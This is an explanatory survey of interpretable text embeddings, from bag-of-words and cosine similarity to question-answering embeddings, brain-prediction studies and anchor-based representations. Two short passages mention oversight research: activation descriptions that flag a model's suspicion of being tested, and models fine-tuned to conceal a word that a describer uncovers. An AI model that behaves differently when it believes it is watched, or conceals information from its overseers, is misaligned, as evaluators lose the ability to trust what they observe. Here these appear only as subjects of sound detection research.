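# Interpretable embeddings that correspond to whole descriptions

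## What embeddings are and what it means for one to carry a description

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model called an encoder produces the list from a sentence, a paragraph or a document, and texts with similar content should get similar lists. Programs use embeddings to find documents that match a search query in meaning but not wording, to group texts, and to fetch passages for a chatbot. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, write the embedding of a text t as e(t) = [v₁, v₂, …, v_d], where each v is a coordinate and d is the number of coordinates, usually between 768 and 4,096. A reader could not tell from these numbers what the text is about. Researchers working on interpretable embeddings therefore try to attach words to them. Older methods tied each number to a single word, while newer ones aim to capture longer meanings, such as a question, a claim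 or a whole paragraph.

Language models also produce lists of this kind. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector it computes at one layer and one token position. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes the model as two parts, a lower part that turns an input s into an activation h(s) and an upper part that turns h(s) into the output. A text embedding is often the average of an encoder's last-layer activations, so the two are closely related and differ mainly in how they are used. Outside programs, such as search engines, compare embeddings with one another, whereas the model's own later layers take activations as input.

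### Why a single coordinate usually has no evident meaning

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose three texts have embeddings with only two coordinates, a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3). The cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. Each of these vectors has length 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine between a and b is therefore (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine between a and c is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

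Rotating the whole plane about its origin so that a lands on (0, 5) moves b to (1.4, 4.8) and c to (5, 0). The cosine between a and b is still 24/25, and the cosine between a and c is still 0. But the first coordinate of a has gone from 3 to 0, so a label such as "about money" on that coordinate would no longer apply. Developers typically train an encoder to get the similarities right, and the similarities don't depend on which way the axes point.

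Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that a claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. Something similar holds inside a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. If one rotates that stream and absorbs the rotation into the neighbouring weights, the model still computes exactly the same function (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026).

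In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that, in practice, individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out more than this argument would lead us to expect. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. But standing out is far from enough to show that a coordinate has a meaning we could write down.

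A neuron, in this literature, is a hidden unit inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks. Each neuron passes its own value through a nonlinear function, so arbitrarily rotating a set of neurons would change the computation. Researchers long thought neurons were uninterpretable too, because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, the idea that a model uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

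That diagnosis is now in dispute. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used written descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. If these results hold up, they support interpreting neurons individually, but they don't show that a single coordinate of a finished text embedding, such as coordinate 412, can be interpreted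 the same way.

### Word counts, and what they miss

The classic readable embedding is the bag-of-words vector, in which the meaning of each coordinate is fixed in advance. Each coordinate corresponds to one word in a vocabulary and counts how often that word occurs. With the vocabulary *an, earlier, promise, regrets, speaker, the, I, wish, never*, the sentence "The speaker regrets an earlier promise" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and anyone with the word list can tell from the vector which words the sentence contains.

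That sentence is a fair description of the text "I wish I had never told them I would come." On the same nine coordinates, the text is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 1), and its other words don't occur in the first sentence either. The cosine is therefore 0, the lowest score, even though the description fits. "An earlier speaker regrets the promise" uses the same six words as the description, so its cosine with the description is 1, the highest score. But its meaning is different, because the speaker is now the earlier one and the promise may be recent.

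Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, call bag-of-words very transparent but note that it cannot match paraphrases. Benchmarks show the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compare methods on seven tests of how well computed similarities agree with human ratings, where 100 would be perfect agreement. Bag-of-words, with 28,996 coordinates, averages 56.22, while AngIE, an encoder trained for the task, averages 85.93 with 1,024. BERT, an older neural language model, scores 54.81 without further training, slightly below bag-of-words. The gain therefore seems to come from training for similarity, which also leaves the axes free to rotate.

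### What a description can attach to

A description such as "the speaker regrets an earlier promise" could belong to a single coordinate, to a direction, or to a whole vector.

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. A single coordinate is the special case where every other coordinate has zero weight. Directions are more durable than coordinates because a direction can be rotated along with the axes. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction represented a change of gender. This pattern is real but inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Some concepts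 also don't fit on a line. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

Yao and colleagues point out that a direction for measuring vectors and a direction for pushing them are different mathematical objects, even when a program stores both as the same array. Doubling the first coordinate of every vector turns a push of (1, 1) into (2, 1), but measuring weights of (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The reading for (3, 4) was 7 before the doubling, and the vector is now (6, 4), for which ½×6 + 4 is still 7. So a direction that detects regret well need not be the one that produces regret when added to a model's activations, which is called steering.

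A whole vector needs a longer description because it may carry many things at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes several short paragraphs about one activation. In one example, the activation comes from the end of a line of verse that finishes with "grab it". The paragraphs describe the poem's form, its jokey tone and a likely upcoming rhyme, "rabbit".

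A description can be a topic, such as "promises", or a proposition, such as "the speaker regrets an earlier promise". Only a proposition can be true or false, and a given text may also leave it open. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) bases its tests on these three possibilities. After a model has read a short story about a chest, the experimenters try to recover from its vectors that "the chest is empty" is true and "the chest contains a key" is false. A vector that encoded only the topics "chest" and "key" could not distinguish "the chest contains a key" from "the chest does not contain a key".

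Generated descriptions often get a text's topic right but misstate what it says. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions.

### Three claims that "this vector means D" can make

Someone who says that a vector means a description D may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

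In the weakest sense, a vector carries a description D if D can be predicted from the vector. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector and returns probabilities for a set of labels, such as "regret" and "no regret". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the underlying quantity as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, the average surprise in a variable. If D is true of half the texts in a collection, its entropy is one bit. If the vector always determines whether D is true, the remaining entropy, H(X|Y), is zero, so the vector carries one bit about D.

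Whether an embedding seems to carry a description D can depend heavily on how D is worded. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Its activations seemed to represent the board poorly when linear probes classified stones as black or white (62–75% accuracy), but the same kind of probe reached 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". An object can also carry information about something without being about it. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, though nobody would say the map is about ink.

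A second, converse claim is that one can recover the vector from D alone. This is much more demanding in one respect, because a description that is easy to predict may contain too little information to rebuild the vector. "The text is in English", for example, is easy to predict from most embeddings but almost useless for rebuilding any of them. Yet recovery does not guarantee prediction, because a description can determine a vector exactly and still contain information that the vector lacks. Anyone can rebuild the bag-of-words vector of the sentence "An earlier speaker regrets the promise" by counting its words, but one cannot tell from the vector whether the speaker or the promise was earlier, because it does not record word order.

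The strongest claim is that the system uses the vector as D says. Harding says that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle get the property wrong. The last condition matters because researchers often want to explain failures. In Harding's made-up case, a model that judges grammar rejects the good sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that reads "verb" from the activation would support the suspicion, but the researcher would still have to remove or correct that information, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the verdict changes. For a text embedding, the equivalent test is whether the program that uses it responds to the vector as the description says, for example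 whether a search ranking changes with the coordinate labelled "regret" in the way the label suggests.

Much of the disagreement is about the difference between this claim and the weaker ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations mention a suspicion of being tested more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the prompts to look realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) replies that the same pattern would appear if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt looks. The experiment shows that the descriptions track something, but not whether that is "the model believes this is a test" or "this prompt is formatted like a benchmark".

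### Five views and a doubt

Researchers disagree about where the words that describe an embedding should come from. One view is that questions should fix the meaning before any text is embedded. Each coordinate of a question-answering embedding is the answer to a written yes/no question, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it represents. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health", which becomes [1, 0, 1] when the questions are whether it is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research.

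Other methods compute the vector from given texts. Wang and colleagues choose a few hundred anchor texts and set each coordinate to the cosine similarity between the input and one of them. Others turn a written description directly into a vector. Anyone with the encoder can repeat the calculation that links the words to the numbers.

A third group of researchers tries to find meanings in embeddings rather than impose them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or a language model then labels each direction after looking at the texts that activate it most. This method is attractive because it may turn up concepts nobody thought to ask about.

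A natural language autoencoder translates a whole activation vector into prose instead of labelling its parts. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Prose can state how the parts of a meaning relate, which a list of labels does badly.

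Finally, some researchers think the right unit is the proposition. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share every topic, so a vector that carries a statement must record who did what to whom. These researchers build vectors from such role assignments, or test whether they can read truth values from a model's learned vectors.

Sceptics, however, argue that many descriptions mostly report the input text or the habits of the model that writes them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual form of this objection, which is that a describer trained to predict the words near an activation can succeed by rewriting the text without using the activation at all. The same paper reports a counterexample in which three copies of one base model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word, received the same prompt. A describer trained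 only on the original model produced three different answers. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations. This answers the objection for a single hidden word, but it is harder to establish how much of a full paragraph comes from the activation.

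## Coordinates defined by yes/no questions

To build a question-answering embedding, someone first writes a list of yes/no questions, and a language model then answers all of them about every text. Because the questions fix each coordinate's meaning in advance, a reader who doubts a coordinate can read the text and answer the question without the model. A user can delete a question they think is irrelevant or unfair without changing the other answers. When a prediction is a weighted sum of the answers, the weights show how much each answer counted. So if the answers are correct, the strongest claim about a vector, that the system uses it as the description says, holds for the weighted sum by construction.

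### Two texts and four questions

Bag-of-words gave "I wish I had never told them I would come" a similarity of 0 to its own description, "The speaker regrets an earlier promise", because the two have no words in common. Four questions are enough to bring them together:

| Question | "I wish I had never told them I would come." | "The speaker regrets an earlier promise." |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text express or report regret? | 1 | 1 |
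| Does it mention a promise or commitment? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention money? | 0 | 0 |
| Does it use the first person? | 1 | 0 |

The vectors are (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying two matching coordinates gives 1 only where both answers are yes, so the sum of the products is the number of shared yeses, here two. The length of each vector is the square root of its number of yeses, so the cosine is 2/(√3 × √2), or about 0.82. The score can also be traced to individual questions. The shared yeses about regret and promise raise it, the different answers about the first person lower it, and the shared no about money has no effect.

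Real systems use from a few dozen to many thousands of questions, and often compute a probability of yes before assigning an answer. Oda and colleagues write coordinate i as aᵢ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where fᵢ(x) is the predicted probability that the answer for text x is yes and τ is a threshold. Raising τ produces fewer yeses, which leaves fewer questions to read but also less information in the vector.

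### Searching for questions instead of weights

In 2023, a system called CHiLL used a language model to answer specialists' yes/no questions about patients' clinical notes, according to Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, had a language model write the questions as well. Most later work starts from their method, QA-Emb.

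Training an ordinary encoder means adjusting millions of weights. In QA-Emb, the only thing to learn about the embedding is the list of questions. Suppose the task is to predict some measurements Y⁽ⁱ⁾ from texts X⁽ⁱ⁾. The best list is then

Q = argmin_Q [ min_θ Σᵢ ‖Y⁽ⁱ⁾ − θᵀ v_Q(X⁽ⁱ⁾)‖ + λ‖θ‖ ]

Here v_Q(X) is the vector of answers to the questions in Q, θ holds the weights that turn answers into predictions, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The inner minimum is easy to find because it is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum with such a penalty. The outer minimum is hard to find because it ranges over sets of English sentences, which can't be adjusted in small steps toward a better solution as numbers can.

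Benara and colleagues therefore settled for a heuristic, asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for relevant questions with six different prompts. In some prompts, they told the model to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience or to list properties of sentences in stories. In others, they told it to summarize examples from the data or to imitate explanations that an earlier study had produced for single spots in the brain.

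Such a list will contain useless and overlapping questions. To prune it, the researchers used an elastic net, a regression with an additional penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Their version sets a question's weights to zero for all outputs or for none, so each question is either kept or dropped. They then refitted the ridge regression on the remaining questions.

Because the coordinates are sentences, a language model can also prune them, which it could not do with the coordinates of an ordinary embedding. In a small test on four collections of texts, including film reviews and financial news, Benara and colleagues started with 100 questions and asked GPT-4 to keep those relevant to each collection. It kept about 26 on average. The researchers measured how much farther apart texts of different classes were than texts of the same class, and this score roughly doubled after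 pruning, from 0.095 to 0.191.

### Three listeners and 674 questions

The main test of QA-Emb was predicting brain activity from the words a person heard. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels, about 100,000 per person. Two open language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered 674 questions about each run of ten words, and the researchers averaged the two models' answers. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict 100 summary components of the brain activity from these averages, adding time-shifted copies of the averages because blood flow lags behind speech. Finally, they converted the predictions back to voxels and compared them with recordings from two stories not used to fit the regression.

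The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. Benara and colleagues report that this was 26% better than Eng1000, an older embedding whose 985 coordinates each record how often a word occurs near one particular word. It was 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best of several LLaMA models, Meta's family of open language models. A correlation of 0.116 is low, but fMRI is noisy and the average probably includes many voxels that hardly respond to language, so the differences between methods are more informative than the correlation itself.

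After pruning, 29 questions reached 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 for all 985 coordinates of Eng1000, though this comparison comes from only one listener. A person can read the 29 questions in a minute or two, and the questions and their weights make up the whole model.

Some of the weights also matched what was known about brain regions. The question of whether a sentence describes a physical setting had high weights in regions that neuroscientists associate with places. The pattern of weights for whether a sentence is grammatically complex resembled the known language network. The question about physical actions had its strongest weights in the right hemisphere, which has little basis in earlier research and could be a discovery or an accident of the data.

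QA-Emb is expensive, since a text needs one model call per question. The researchers reduced the cost by distillation, which means training one network to imitate the output of another. They took RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, gave it 674 outputs and trained it on LLaMA-3's answers for 123,203 ten-word passages. A single pass through this network produces all 674 answers. On the test stories it agreed with LLaMA-3 on 88.5% of them, and the brain predictions barely suffered:

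| Listener | Separate model calls | One network, yes/no | One network, probabilities | Eng1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.117 |
| Average | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.097 |

More than one answer in ten differs, but this does little harm to the predictions because each one pools many questions and many overlapping passages. Pooling does not help someone reading one coordinate of one text. In the table, the advantage over Eng1000 is about 5% for the first listener and 29% for the second, and the averages imply a gain of about 18%, not 26%.

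### From 674 questions to 35

The same group made a bolder claim a year later. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, treat each question as a small theory. "Some brain areas respond to language about time" becomes "Does the input mention time?", and the theory does well if the answers help to predict the recordings. They began with 606 questions and kept 35, which reached a test correlation of 0.097, or 13.9% better than Eng1000. (Eng1000 itself must have scored about 0.085 here, lower than before, so the correlations in the two studies are not comparable.)

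The researchers then added five listeners whose data had played no part in choosing the questions. Across all eight listeners, the 35 questions beat LLaMA embeddings, which had been ahead in the 2024 study, by an average of 12.0%. With only five training stories (about 75 minutes of listening), the lead over the best competitor grew to 43.4%.

A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts most of these results but doubts that the questions lead because they are readable. The reviewer notes that LLaMA clearly outperforms the questions for one of the three original listeners, and that the questions' advantage for another disappears when the regression predicts all voxels instead of 100 summary components. LLaMA was also given only ten words of context, the same as the questions, though it can use far more. The 43% gain seems to be a rise from about 0.015 to about 0.025. The researchers also apparently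 chose the 35 questions using the full training data before testing them with little data, which gives the questions an advantage.

As a useful control, the reviewer proposes cutting LLaMA's embeddings down to 35 coordinates by the same kind of selection. If those unreadable coordinates did as well, the lead would come from having few coordinates, and readability would be a benefit gained without reducing performance. That would still be a good result for question-answering embeddings, but a more modest one than the study's framing suggests.

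Singh and colleagues have better evidence from a follow-up experiment. They had a language model write two hours of stories in which each paragraph emphasized one of the 35 questions, such as whether the text mentions a location. They also reused some suitable recordings from an earlier study. One listener heard the stories in the scanner, and the researchers compared the response to each kind of paragraph with the map of weights for the matching question. The correlation was positive for 33 of the 35 questions, with a mean of 0.16 across the cortex. Among the best-predicted 1% of voxels the mean was 0.43, though only 8 questions were individually significant. A map that only fitted quirks of the original podcasts probably wouldn't match these new responses. But paragraphs about a location differ from other paragraphs in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that "location" exactly describes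 what a region responds to.

The method worked less well on electrocorticography, which records from electrodes directly on the brain and follows speech much more closely in time. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, a summary by the research group, reports that 35 questions outperform even black-box models on both kinds of data. But the electrode model combined the questions with features of the sound, and it roughly matched GPT-2 XL, an older language model, at many time lags. The reviewer points out that the questions alone were among the weakest models on these recordings.

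### Writing questions by contrast

In a brain study, researchers can identify a bad question because it doesn't help predict the brain data. A general-purpose embedding has no such target and must separate texts on any subject. Sun and colleagues argue that asking a language model for relevant questions isn't enough, because the questions are too generic and too many have the answer "yes" for almost every text. Their method, CQG-MBQA, gives the model a set of texts and has it write questions that distinguish between them.

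The method begins by embedding a large corpus with an ordinary encoder and grouping the embeddings into clusters. For each cluster, the language model receives a few texts from inside it (positives), some from neighbouring clusters (hard negatives) and some from elsewhere in the corpus (easy negatives). The model is instructed to write questions whose answer is yes for every positive and no for every negative. When Oda and colleagues reran the method for comparison, they used 6 positives, 18 hard negatives and 18 easy negatives.

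The hard negatives do most to make a question specific. Sun and colleagues give the example of a cluster about whales and dolphins, with neighbouring clusters about sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" also gets a yes for sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also gets one for giraffes. Asking whether the animal navigates and hunts by echolocation separates the whales and dolphins from all three neighbours. Bats would also get a yes, though they were in none of the groups, so a question written for one cluster can carry information about texts outside it.

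Language models don't always follow such instructions, so the method tests each question on fresh texts:

quality = (yeses among positives / number of positives) − (yeses among negatives / number of negatives)

Suppose the fresh sample has five positives, three hard negatives and two easy negatives, as in Oda and colleagues' rerun. For the whale cluster, the answer to "Does it live in water?" might be yes for all five positives and all three hard negatives, which are about sharks. The question's quality is then 5/5 − 3/5 = 0.4. The answer to the echolocation question is yes for all five positives and none of the negatives, so its quality is 1. A question with the same answer for every text has a quality of 0.

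The method then goes through the best questions from each cluster and drops any that are very similar to one it has already kept, again measuring similarity with an ordinary encoder. In the rerun, 5,000 clusters yielded 16,419 questions after this filtering.

The contrast seems to matter. Sun and colleagues ran QA-Emb-style questions through the same answering procedure, and these averaged 65.20 on the standard similarity tests, compared with 77.60 for the contrastive questions.

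### Answers read off an opaque embedding

Answering becomes much more expensive with thousands of questions. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a standard search collection, would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, even with 20 questions in each prompt. They paid $31 for answers on only about 1,000 texts per question and trained small networks, called answer heads, to supply the rest. With the heads, answering the questions for the whole collection costs about $41.

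An ordinary encoder first turns the text t into an embedding e = Enc(t). Head number i, a small network Cᵢ, takes e and produces a score, and the coordinate is

yᵢ = 1 if σ(Cᵢ(e)) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only the heads and leaves the encoder as it was. The heads reproduce 96% of the language model's answers, although a high match rate is easier to reach when most answers are no.

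The only input to these heads is e, which is the kind of opaque embedding the method is supposed to replace. Each head is a probe, and the readable vector is a list of several thousand probe results. If the encoder maps two texts to the same embedding, every head outputs the same answer for both, however different the texts are. If the encoder fails to preserve a "not", no question about the negated fact can recover it. A user who wants to know why a head answered yes has to examine the unreadable numbers in e.

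QA-Emb doesn't remove the problem of opacity, because the language model that answers its questions is opaque too. But when a language model answers a question directly, it processes the text and the question together and can look for the relevant detail. Sun and colleagues' encoder compresses the text before any question is asked, so the heads can use only the information that remains. Benara and colleagues' distilled network falls in between, because they trained the encoder itself on the answers, which could help it keep the information the 674 questions need.

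### Questions from a medical dictionary

Oda and colleagues contribute a hierarchy of contrastive questions, arranged from general to specific. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes both where the questions come from and how the coordinates get their values.

They divide five million medical paragraphs from the PubMed archive into 2,500 clusters. Software finds the diseases, drugs and other medical entities in each cluster and links them to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, a reference work that groups the synonyms for each concept under one code. The language model's prompt contains the names and descriptions of a cluster's concepts along with the positive and negative texts. After filtering, 8,855 questions remain. Removing the concepts from the prompt lowered the best version's average retrieval score from 41.10 to 37.69 on a 100-point scale, so the reference work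 seems to improve the questions.

One version of QIME fills in the coordinates by training answer heads, as Sun and colleagues do. The other version is new and requires no training. It embeds the text and all the questions with the same medical encoder, then sets the coordinates to 1 for the 256 questions whose embeddings are most similar to the text's and to 0 for the rest. A refinement skips questions that are too similar to ones already chosen. This version takes less compute and retrieves documents better than the trained heads (41.10 against 32.15).

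But a 1 now means that the question is about the same sort of thing as the text, not that the answer is yes. One of Tang and colleagues' examples is a note about a lung cancer patient with chest pain, whose scan showed no blocked artery but did show that the cancer had spread. One of the three top-ranked questions asks about evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart. The note doesn't mention any infection, so the answer is no, yet the coordinate is 1. Tang and colleagues present the example as a success, and the questions are a reasonable list of related topics, but the vector is wrong as a set of answers. A clinician who read each 1 as a yes, as is natural with question-answering embeddings, could conclude that the patient has an infected heart. A one-line note and a full abstract would also each get exactly 256 ones.

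### What nobody asked

"An earlier speaker regrets the promise" and "The speaker regrets an earlier promise" get the same answers to the four example questions, so their similarity is 1. A fifth question, about whether the promise came earlier, would separate them, but someone has to think of it, and the vectors don't show that it is missing.

Writing the questions automatically doesn't remove this limit, which then depends on the source used to generate them. The contrastive method looks for questions that separate clusters produced by an ordinary encoder. A question about sarcasm would probably score close to 0, because sarcastic texts turn up in every cluster. QIME similarly depends on its reference work, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps or outdated entries in it can limit the embedding.

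A later brain study, *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much a list can leave out. It replaces the yes/no questions with 65 properties from an earlier theory of how the brain represents concepts, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. Four language models rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each property applies to a word in its context, so "knife" can be rated more unpleasant in a sentence about an injury than in one about vegetables. In a study with 921 participants, human ratings changed with context in the same direction as the models' ratings, although the models' ratings were about a point lower on average.

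Kolling and colleagues compared these ratings with the 35 yes/no questions on recordings from seven people. The two did about equally well over the whole brain, but in two regions associated with meaning, the ratings uniquely accounted for significantly more activity than the questions did. The comparison therefore revealed that the 35 questions had left out something the brain responds to. The 65 properties are also a fixed list, and Kolling and colleagues note that they may miss aspects of meaning too.

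A related difficulty, raised in the assessment in *Open reviews*, is that rotating the 35 answers into 35 mixtures of answers would change every weight but leave the predictions unchanged. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the brain divides up language the way the questions do, since they are only one convenient set of axes among many. The reviewer's example is that early visual areas have positive weights for a question about introspection in people who were only listening to stories. It is hard to see what that could mean.

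Benara and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the language model sees the texts for which the current questions give the worst predictions and is asked for new questions about them. This requires a target to predict, such as a brain recording, so that a missing question shows up as a prediction error. Without such a target, the two sentences about the promise get the same vector.

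## Vectors computed from a written description or a reference text

Several methods let a text define a coordinate or a direction. This is useful because a text can include details that nobody thought to put in a list of questions, or that are hard to phrase as questions. For example, a lawyer looking for complaints like one on file may find it easier to supply that complaint than to list everything that makes it relevant.

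### Encyclopedia articles as coordinates

An early example is explicit semantic analysis, from Gabrilovich and Markovitch's *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2007). Each coordinate stands for a whole Wikipedia article, and its value measures how strongly the words of a text point to that article. The method needs only word counts. In their fuller account, *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014), the weight of word i in article j is

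T[i, j] = (1 + log count(i, j)) × log(n / dfᵢ)

where count(i, j) is how often the word occurs in the article, n is the number of articles and dfᵢ is the number of articles that contain the word. A word that occurs in every article gets log 1 = 0 and has no influence, while a rare word that one article uses often gets a high weight there. After a correction for length, a text's vector is the average of its words' vectors. In "I purchased a mouse and a screen", the word "mouse" points to articles about rodents and about computers, and "screen" points to articles about windows and about computers. Averaging strengthens the computer articles, because both words point to them.

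Gabrilovich and Markovitch kept 171,332 of 910,989 articles, discarding those that were very short, poorly linked or otherwise unhelpful. The vector for the headline "Bernanke takes charge" had high values for the articles on the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan and inflation, though the headline mentions none of them. The vectors' correlation with human ratings of relatedness was 0.75 for pairs of words, up from the best earlier result of 0.56, and 0.72 for short news reports, up from 0.60. But word order has no effect on the vectors, as with bag-of-words.

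Gabrilovich and Markovitch credited their results partly to each article covering one natural concept. Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, tested this on the same news reports by replacing the articles. The correlation with human ratings was 0.784 with 10,000 Wikipedia articles as coordinates, 0.767 with articles merged at random in groups of ten, and 0.795 with Reuters news stories. The vectors built from merged articles worked almost as well as the originals, even though a coordinate made from ten unrelated articles has no meaning that anyone could state.

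They also replaced the articles with random numbers, which scored 0.716, about the same as comparing the texts' word counts directly (0.717). Random numbers can score this well because measuring vectors along many random directions roughly preserves the angles between them. They provide no basis for giving rare words extra weight, so the fair comparison is with Wikipedia articles without that weighting. Those scored only 0.724, so the articles' content contributed little by itself on this test. A good similarity score is therefore poor evidence that each coordinate means what its article's title suggests.

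### Similarity to an anchor text

Newer methods compare embeddings from a trained encoder instead of word counts. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose some anchors and describe every other item by its similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)))

Relative representations solve the problem that rotation causes for labels. In the earlier example with a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3), suppose b and c are the anchors. The relative representation of a is then (0.96, 0). Rotating the plane so that a moves to (0, 5) leaves its relative representation unchanged, because the anchors rotate with it.

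Moschella and colleagues observed that training the same network twice often gives nearly the same arrangement of points in a different orientation. They also compared two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. For about 20,000 words, they took the word's vector from one set and looked for the most similar vectors in the other. With the original coordinates, the search practically never found the same word. With coordinates relative to 300 random anchor words, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 would mean that the same word always came first. The match wasn't exact, as the two relative vectors for a word had an average cosine of 0.86. A label defined by an anchor can therefore remain largely valid when the encoder changes, unlike a label for one of the original coordinates.

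LDIR, Wang and colleagues' method, uses this idea to make text embeddings readable. The anchors come from a corpus of about 6.8 million sentences, and coordinate j of a text t is cos(Enc(aⱼ), Enc(t)), where aⱼ is the jth anchor and Enc is an ordinary encoder. Similar anchors would produce nearly identical coordinates, so Wang and colleagues choose dissimilar anchors with farthest point sampling. The usual version of this algorithm starts from any text and repeatedly adds the one whose nearest anchor is farthest away.

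Suppose six texts lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10, and the text at 0 is the first anchor. The table gives each remaining text's distance to its nearest anchor.

| Position | Anchor at 0 | Anchors at 0 and 10 | Anchors at 0, 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | anchor |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | anchor | anchor |

The largest distance in the first column is 10, so the text at 10 becomes the second anchor. The text at 9 was almost as far from 0, but it is now only 1 away from an anchor, so the algorithm picks 6 next and then 2. Wang and colleagues found that this generally worked better than choosing anchors at random, although random choice worked as well with 800 anchors. Using cluster centres as anchors worked worst, apparently because the centres were too similar to one another.

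They report that 200 to 500 anchors are enough, whereas general-purpose question-answering embeddings have needed around 10,000 questions. One reason is that a cosine can take many values, while a yes/no answer can take only two. The number of useful anchors is also limited. If all embeddings have length 1, each cosine is a weighted sum of the text's original coordinates, with the anchor's coordinates as weights. For an encoder with 1,024 coordinates, 1,024 independent anchors would therefore determine the embedding completely, and more anchors would add no information. Using fewer anchors loses some differences between texts, but apparently not many that matter for similarity. With AngIE as the encoder, 200 anchors averaged 81.99 on the similarity tests and 500 averaged 82.82, compared with 85.93 for AngIE itself.

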